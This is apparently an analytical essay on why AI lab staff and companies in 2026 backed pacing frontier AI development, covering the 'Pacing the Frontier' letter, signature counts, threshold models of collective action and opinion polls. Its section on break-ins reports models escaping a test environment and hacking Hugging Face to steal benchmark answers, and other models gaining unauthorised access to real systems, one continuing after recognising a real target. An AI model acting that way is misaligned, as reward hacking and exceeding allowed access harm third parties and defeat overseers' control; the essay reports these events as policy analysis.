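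They don't specify the tools. A technical tool might be a way for outsiders to check whether a lab or country has really slowed its training. A governance tool might be a treaty, or an agency that can order a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs want the government to provide a neutral check of this kind, so that every company has to follow the same rules at the same time.

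The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It names no bill or agency, and it doesn't set a level of danger at which pacing should begin. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause." The US government could grant the request by funding research and diplomacy, without passing any binding rules. Signing it is therefore weaker evidence of support for regulation than signing the 2024 letter was, and it belongs around the second step.

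The saved copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list includes public comments from seventy of the launch-day signatories. They show that people who disagreed with each other signed the same statement, and the total counts them all equally. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding oversight of frontier AI "now, before it's too late." Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement," because he opposes regulatory capture and distrusts what governments might do with the technology.

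The most senior names included Amodei and several of his co-founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The list also included software engineers, recruiters and salespeople, as well as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that September. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the one conspicuous absence.

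The letter gained signatures slowly after launch, although it was in the news around the world. It had 1,134 on the first day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 verified signatories on 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. About a week into August, *suddenly everyones discovered stationery*, by the newsletter writer sunshinefm, put the total at 1,350, a rise of 19% in roughly ten days.

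### When the employer agrees

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves AI. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

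This makes the letter harder to interpret as a measure of staff opinion. An OpenAI engineer who signed in 2024 was opposing company policy, while one who signed in 2026 was agreeing with it. The 2026 letter launched with 330 OpenAI signatories, 22 times as many as in 2024, and some of that increase surely reflects greater worry. But OpenAI also had far more employees by then, the request was milder, and the company approved of it, so we can't separate these effects by comparing the two totals.

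Meta's signatures may be more informative, because the employees who signed knew they were disagreeing with Zuckerberg, who controls the company. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that on the same day he posted a rejection of this approach, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised control was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist had signed, along with 61 other employees. A low proportion of signatories is to be expected, since Meta is much larger than Anthropic and most of its staff don't work on frontier models.

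A company also gives up little by endorsing the letter. Four days before it appeared, a coalition that Microsoft had organised published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued against relying only on closed models. Willison notes that OpenAI signed that letter later, while Anthropic did not. A company can support both letters without contradicting itself, but freely downloadable frontier models would make a later slowdown harder to enforce. OpenAI could endorse both because neither required it to say which aim took priority.

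### What share of employees signed?

Andrew Trask's figures for the evening of 28 July, here in full from thezvi, include a total for the three companies.

| Company | Signatures | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The headcounts are rough because they come from LinkedIn, which counts everyone who lists a company as their employer. They include some people who have left, miss employees who don't use the site, and cover salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. The true share at Google DeepMind is probably lower than 1.9%, because the signature count covers anyone who works at Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud, while the headcount of 10,219 can only be the approximate size of Google DeepMind.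 Google as a whole employs many times that number.

Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice. This error is probably small. The copy of the list saved that day has 533 for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI and 191 for Google, and people who signed later that evening could account for most of the difference from Trask's counts.

This makes the exact shares uncertain, but it doesn't change which company ranks higher. For Anthropic and OpenAI to have had equal shares, one of the headcounts would have to be wrong by a factor of almost three.

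It's harder to tell what the 96% who had not signed thought. Some had presumably not seen the letter on its first day, and others may not have been asked to sign. Some may have thought it too weak, or disliked giving the lead to the Trump administration. Employees could also have supported the idea without signing. Altman and Hassabis, who each head a lab, had both publicly favoured having a way to slow down, but neither was among the prominent signatories. Later signatures didn't raise the share much. Even if all 1,350 signatories in August had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only about 5% of the staff.

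The shares also don't account for rank. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people, and notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The share of researchers who signed would be more useful than the share of all employees, but nobody has calculated it.

But we can't assume that nearly all the silent employees agreed. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman, whom it had just fired. The comparison is imperfect, because that was a much smaller company in the middle of a crisis, and the employees' own jobs and shares were at stake. But it shows that a general dislike of signing letters can't fully explain the 3.3% figure.

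### Surveys and newspaper reports

A confidential survey of a random sample of lab employees could settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one that asks whether they want regulation.

The closest evidence on how many lab employees want regulation is a survey of 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society, described in *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Respondents overwhelmingly supported practices such as assessing risks before release and letting third parties audit models. But the questions were about what labs should do, and someone can think a lab should hire auditors without wanting a law that requires it.

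The sample was also unusual. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the full paper on the survey, lists the participants who agreed to be named. At least eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, including several specialists in safety or governance. Four of those eleven (Zachary Kenton, Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong and Rohin Shah) later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. So the survey and the letter partly record the views of the same people, who were already thinking about these risks in 2023.

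AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, is running a newer, anonymous survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI about their concerns and how they raise them. AIWI has promised a report but won't compare companies, and the survey covers disclosure rather than law.

The remaining evidence comes from journalism. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

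Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, and employees will tell a reporter things they would never sign. But it is a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn lists at the two companies, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to the press. "Many" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them. The story is good evidence of a serious internal argument, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side.

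An employee can also fear releasing a model without wanting a law. People inside the labs are discussing keeping the most capable models for internal use, which a company can do without legislation. In his comment on the July letter, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned against rules that apply only to public models, because they could lead labs to keep their most advanced systems where outsiders can't see them. An employee who shares that worry might oppose a bill that requires licenses only for releases, because it would leave dangerous internal models unsupervised.

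### Why people wait for others to sign

If some employees are more worried than they admit, the standard explanation comes from the economist Timur Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran described preference falsification, in which people hide their real opinion in public because they fear punishment for stating it. In his account, a person deciding what to say weighs the reward or punishment they expect from others against the discomfort of living a lie, and also considers whether speaking could change anything. The punishment usually shrinks as more people say the same thing openly, so each person will stop pretending once some number of others have spoken up.

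A group can stay silent even when most of its members privately agree, because each member is watching what the others do. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents.

In the threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten employees are considering whether to sign a letter. The first will sign even if nobody else has, the second will sign once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. After the first employee signs, the second does too, then the third, until all ten have signed.

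If the second employee is missing, perhaps on holiday that week, the first still signs, but the next most willing person needs to see two signatures and sees only one. The letter gets no more signatures, and eight people who would have signed stay silent, although none of them has changed their mind.

In general, the letter stops gaining signatures once everyone willing to sign at the current count has signed. The wording matters because it can move everyone's threshold at once. Suppose that one of the nine remaining employees is already willing to sign first, and a milder text lets each of the other eight sign after one fewer colleague than before. The nine thresholds now run from zero to eight without a gap, and all nine employees sign. A harsher text that raised the original ten thresholds by one would get no signatures, because nobody would be willing to go first.

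| Situation | Others each person waits for | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten employees | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second employee missing | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Second employee missing, milder wording | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
| Ten employees, harsher wording | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |

These four groups are nearly the same group of people, though the last column alone makes them look very different. The number of people who sign a letter therefore may not reflect how much worry is behind it. The same caution applies to the jump from around 120 signatures in 2024 to more than a thousand in 2026.

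*Pacing the Frontier* lowered employees' thresholds for signing in several ways. It let people sign anonymously, and nearly a quarter did at launch. It listed chief scientists at the top of the page, and a nervous engineer probably cares more about whether the boss has signed than about the exact total. Above all, it asked only for the option to slow down, which employees can support whether they want to slow down today or expect never to need to. Mowshowitz also credits the word "pacing," which avoids the associations of "pause" and "shutdown," and the decision not to spell out the worst dangers.

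Several signatories understood that the list would be a signal to their colleagues. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge," meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at different labs, and in China and the US, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

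The theory explains the letter's anonymous signatures and the importance of its wording, but it doesn't easily explain the slow growth after launch. Anyone waiting for a few hundred colleagues to go first could see more than a thousand names on the first day. If only the fear of standing alone had held back a large hidden majority, the total should have climbed much faster. People may look at their own team rather than the whole industry, in which case a thousand names elsewhere might not reassure someone whose manager and closest colleagues haven't signed. Or most of the remaining staff may have been indifferent, busy or unconvinced. The model shows how private worry might become public all at once, but we can't use it to estimate how much worry is still private because nobody has measured anyone's threshold.

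Social pressure at the labs can also lead people to hide doubts about AI risk. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed the letter, an employee who found it alarmist may have thought it wiser to keep quiet, or even to sign. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy felt a different pressure, and reassured "my accelerationist followers" that he would fight any permanent pause.

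### Does careful wording understate the danger?

A letter that attracts signatures by asking for little may leave out too much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, made this complaint clause by clause.

He started with the claim in the opening sentence that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed." In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept a joint statement that better commutes were not guaranteed.

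Soares's more interesting objection is to the phrase "emerging risks." The public will probably take it to mean serious but fairly ordinary problems, like the July break-in at Hugging Face. He suspects that many signatories had in mind AI that improves itself, hides its tracks and eventually displaces humanity. If he is right, the letter has over a thousand signatures partly because its wording lets insiders express an extreme fear that outsiders will read as moderate. He also objected that "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound like something normal techniques can handle. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

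Mowshowitz conceded much of this. He too found the first sentence too soft, and he preferred Soares's version of the key clause, since the word "may" already protects a cautious signatory. But he thought many people would not have signed if the letter had said "stop", so he supported the final text. He accepted that the ambiguity was deliberate. On security measures, he replied that the letter calls them necessary without claiming they are enough, and that people can argue later about what would be enough.

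The comments suggest that Mowshowitz is right that stronger wording would have lost signatures. Hadfield, Sawyer and viemccoy all supported the letter while rejecting a stop, or at least doubting that one was needed yet, and they would probably have refused to sign Soares's version. But Soares is right that the statement doesn't tell lawmakers what lab employees fear. Lawmakers would learn more from the comments. One anonymous commenter from Anthropic writes that politicians suspect AI's capabilities are marketing, when the debate inside the companies is whether AI will advance itself past human control "in two years or four."

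Soares's worry about the mild wording would be more serious if that wording had committed the signatories to a mild position, but Pachocki, the second name on the list, went much further within six weeks. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer," as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on 9 September. Amodei's essay on pacing came out three days later, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had all backed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The quick agreement is consistent with each lab having waited for another to go first, although all four had also been watching the same alarming events that summer.

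## Do new capabilities and security incidents change minds inside the labs?

Some of the events that alarmed people at the labs in 2026 involved a model doing something that no earlier model could, while others involved a model doing something its makers had not wanted. The two kinds of event support different rules, though news reports often conflate them. If a model is merely very good at hacking, the obvious remedy is to test it before release and restrict who can use it, but a rule about releases can't prevent a model from hacking someone while its makers are still testing it.

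A company's admission of a security incident also deserves more trust than its announcement of a new capability. A company that announces a frighteningly capable model is advertising the model as well as warning about it, but it has much less to gain from admitting that its model broke into someone else's computers.

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios credits the announcement with pushing the Trump administration to act as gatekeeper for new models. The British government's AI Security Institute then tested a preview version on exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert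 Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*.

In June, Senator Mark Warner argued for faster testing of models before release, citing what he had heard from the general who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. According to Warner's account, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that social media posts then misreported the exercise as a real breach.

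Mythos clearly alarmed officials, but its effect on people at the labs is harder to show. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing covered cyberattacks and came two months after the announcement, which is consistent with Mythos having influenced it. But he had already asked for mandatory tests in 2023, when no model could do what Mythos can. Mythos may have persuaded him that such a law had become urgent, or only that Congress would now listen.

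Other insiders did base their arguments on what models can do. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and pointed to results on CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests in which AI agents find and exploit real software flaws. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that many frontier capabilities have both peaceful and harmful uses, which "may justify pacing at this point."

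In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the model because of its hacking skill, and that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was responding to what the model might be able to do. But OpenAI had disclosed that attack less than three weeks earlier, which may have made it more cautious than it would have been in the spring.

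### AI that does AI research

On 4 June Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Axios reported that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to carry out a globally coordinated pause in AI development. By Nolan's summary, Anthropic argued that the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development if it kept accelerating.

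The 80% figure measures only code, and research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. But people who work with these systems every day can see the change directly. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and is now at Google, called the recent pace "a shock." Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to head off new risks, and will eventually face a problem that needs more time.

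Geoff Penington of OpenAI made the most useful statement, because he described a change in his own attitude. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, he said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wishes they were harder to find. He did not mention an accident.

### The break-ins

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. It had been measuring how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. They also used a few accounts on other services. OpenAI found no sign that their actions had any aim beyond a good score. The test was ExploitGym, one of the two that Song cited, so the same exercise produced evidence of both hacking skill and a failure of control.

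According to a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the escape began on 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

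The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Mythos 5 inferred that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

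Both companies slowed some of their work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms. OpenAI shut off the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack and brought in outside reviewers. It also suspended many research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a bigger concession. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's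 safety rules, so the pause can't be attributed to the incident alone.

### Focusing events

Political scientists call a crisis or disaster that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of why governments take up some problems and ignore others, John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions mostly develop separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. A focusing event can help bring the three together briefly, and people with a proposal ready then hurry to get it adopted. Kingdon thought such events rarely achieve this alone and usually strengthen a worry that people already have.

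Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more strictly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The last condition matters because powerful groups then have little time to prepare a reassuring account. Birkland also found that an event has more effect when organised groups are ready to use it.

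The Hugging Face attack fits most of this definition. It was sudden and apparently unprecedented, and although it did limited damage, it suggested that worse could happen. It fits the last condition less well, because the public learned who was responsible from OpenAI, in an announcement that included an explanation and a list of fixes.

Events in Congress closely followed Kingdon's pattern. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example of the danger. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so they probably had much of it ready. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited both companies' incidents as proof of the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI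 Innovation* (2026). A coalition of policy groups demanded a federal investigation, writing that "we could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," according to ARI's *AI policy leaders urge Trump administration to investigate OpenAI security incident*.

Wang (2026) argues in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that the campaign was premeditated. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members have long worried about AI. Wang traces links between the movement and the two nonprofits that helped organise the staff letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and argues that advocates exploited the incident. They may well have, but Kingdon would expect advocates to use any suitable crisis, and the organisers' long-held beliefs do little to explain why more than a thousand other people signed.

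### What the incident can and cannot explain

The dates rule out the incident as a cause of the year's earlier proposals.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could OpenAI's disclosure have caused it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 March | Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic published an essay on restraining AI development | No |
| 4 June | Anthropic called for a way to pause together | No |
| June to mid-July | Amodei, Hassabis and Altman published their designs for regulation | No |
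| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident | |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped its cyber tests | Yes; Anthropic says it did |
| 28 July | Lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* | Not the central idea, but perhaps some of the signatures |
| 18 August | OpenAI revealed its two-week training pause | Yes, together with the evidence about Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei called for the industry to slow down | Yes; he cites it, together with automated AI research |

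Employees can learn things before the public does, so these dates show only roughly when insiders knew. Some people at OpenAI must have known about the attack before 21 July, and Carlsmith could have seen Mythos at work before April. But Amodei published his proposal for testing before the attack took place.

The staff letter is the hardest case, because it appeared exactly a week after the disclosure. The organisers don't appear to have said when they began drafting it, but it was probably before 21 July. Seven days would be a short time to agree on a text that OpenAI helped to shape and then collect more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies. The letter's main idea was also seven weeks old when the letter appeared. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the letter as building directly on Anthropic's call in June, and Anthropic cited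 its June research when it endorsed the letter.

The letter is about automated AI research and doesn't mention Hugging Face. Its writers may have thought the incident unimportant, or they may have left it out because a letter that dwelt on OpenAI's worst embarrassment of the year would have been awkward for OpenAI's staff to sign and for the company to endorse.

The signatories could write more freely in their personal comments, but none of the first 42 comments on the saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* names the incident. Most are about speed, competition between labs and countries, or the need to prepare before a crisis. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, came closest, writing in a separate statement that recent events, presumably including the incident, had shown that "we need to dedicate more resources than we thought to alignment." Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse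 On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Roon, a well-known OpenAI researcher who also signed, as seeming "spooked" by it, but this is an outsider's reading of his posts.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that for many people it was probably "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to." That seems right, and Kingdon would predict the same. The incident made an existing worry harder to dismiss. It may have persuaded some hesitant people to sign, but probably not people who weren't already worried.

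Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July is a rough test of whether news of break-ins was driving people to sign the letter. If it was, a second disclosure, from the lab best known for caution, should have produced another wave of signatures. The letter gained only about 50 in the next three days. But many of the most willing people had already signed, so the small rise doesn't prove that the news had no effect.

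The lower signing rate at OpenAI, where the famous accident happened, doesn't show whether incidents change minds either. Anthropic had found its own incidents on 24 July, four days before the letter appeared, but it's unclear how many of its staff knew.

The incident more plausibly changed what people asked for after July. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have a way to slow AI development, and the staff letter asked for much the same. By September, Amodei wanted the industry to actually slow down. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported that Altman was calling for slower development too. Amodei had also shifted his emphasis from testing finished models to having outsiders monitor training as it happened. The incident could explain that shift, because it occurred inside a lab and involved a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. Automated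 research could explain it equally well, since that also happens before release.

Altman's case is similar. He said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," according to Axios. Yet when he explained on a podcast why AI might need pacing, he cited the models' growing capabilities, saying that society needed time to "harden around some of these new capability levels." He had also published his plan for an international regulator before the incident was disclosed. The incident seems to have changed how urgent the problem felt to him more than what he wanted governments to do.

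Zvi Mowshowitz, who doesn't work at a lab, describes more clearly how his views changed. He says that before the attack he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down for its own sake, but would have supported mandatory safety tests that could stop an individual lab. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems. He already supported a law, but the attack made him think the danger was closer.

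### Fixes or laws?

Engineers usually respond to an accident by finding the fault and repairing it. On this view, incidents lead to tighter security and more monitoring, but give people at the labs no particular reason to conclude that Congress should act.

The companies' own reports support this view. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic called for a law in its disclosure. OpenAI listed patches, stricter controls and better monitoring. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and more alignment research could overcome this type of risk. Even Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, concluded that AI safety "will be solved in the open," with broad access to AI for defenders. McCoy's first conclusion from recent events was that alignment needed more resources, which a lab can provide without legislation.

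But companies don't usually set out their views on legislation in accident reports. Both companies endorsed the staff letter as well as making repairs, so fixes and government action are partly compatible. Who changed position is more telling. Anthropic and OpenAI had published designs for regulation before the disclosure, and both went further afterwards. Zuckerberg, who was already sceptical, rejected the pacing approach a week after the disclosure. An incident that converts few opponents can still matter, but it is weaker evidence of minds changing than the September statements alone suggest.

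One reply to the technical view is that a lab can fix only the failures it notices. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes scenarios of AI's future, was asked why companies couldn't simply learn from each incident. He answered that a very capable, misaligned system might conceal its failings until it no longer needed to. Anthropic's review revealed a milder version of the problem. Nobody had checked carefully enough to notice its incidents, though nothing suggests that Claude was hiding them. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

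Another reply is that a company can abandon a voluntary fix. Axios noted that in February 2026 Anthropic loosened its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and said that pacing means labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. So far labs have done it by choice. Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained in her comment on the staff letter that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again." She wanted the industry to redirect more of its effort to safety research, so this frustration doesn't always turn into support for a law.

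Repairs can also build support for regulation less directly, because they take money and time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and says that moving research to safer systems caused serious delays. A lab that takes on this expense and delay alone has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same. The proposal in Altman and Brockman's November memo to require proof of safeguards from every company is consistent with that motive.

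## What has raised public concern about AI, and does it reach the labs?

Most of the companies backed away from AI regulation in 2025 and returned to supporting it in 2026, but the share of Americans who wanted more of it rose only slightly. In April 2025, 69% of adults told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Eleven months later the figure was 74%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Weeks after the first poll, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval of new models would be "disastrous", so companies don't just follow the majority. If public opinion did influence them in 2026, something besides the size of the majority must have changed, such as how much people cared or what they could do about it.

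### Unease, regulation and extinction

Disliking AI, wanting laws to regulate it, and expecting it to kill people are separate attitudes, and polls on them have changed in different ways.

Pew Research Center regularly asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, 38% of adults were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among adults under 30, however, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

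Other pollsters found that opinion of AI has worsened more recently. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, and the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the public had heard of Mythos or the Hugging Face attack. It was 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

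Views about speed barely moved either. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In late September, after the break-ins and the calls for a slowdown, 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The comparison is rough because Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure," and 16% did.

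Public support for regulating AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported that 76% said that same month that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But in an Ipsos poll described in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, only 50% wanted government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 41% preferred a minor one. The large majorities for "more" regulation probably include many people who want only a little more.

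Support for regulation also doesn't depend on disliking AI. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 29% of heavy AI users expect AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never use it. But Millman reports that daily users are about as likely as non-users to say government regulates AI too little (73% and 76%). People can want regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

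Fear of extinction was already common when few people had used a chatbot. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May 2023 poll in which 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported that 62% of registered US voters in October 2026 worried that AI might escape control and endanger humanity's future. The questions and samples differ, so the similarity between the percentages is partly luck, but there is no sign that worry surged between the polls.

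A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only 38% were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone more worried about misuse might want strict rules about who can use a model but see little point in limiting automated AI research. Most people don't want a ban. Given four options about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

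The table compares answers to questions that the same pollster asked more than once.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52%, August 2023 | 52%, June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| Government does not do enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
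| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |

### Data centres and electricity bills

Public opinion changed fastest on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They use a lot of land, water and electricity. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that three separate trackers, including Gallup, found opinion shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026.

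Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of adults opposed having a data centre nearby, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. Gallup first asked about data centres that March, so its poll can't show whether opinion had changed. Annenberg's figures are better evidence of change because its pollsters repeated their question, and opposition was still rising well after March. Annenberg found lower opposition than Gallup, probably because it offered a neutral option, which a quarter of respondents chose in the summer.

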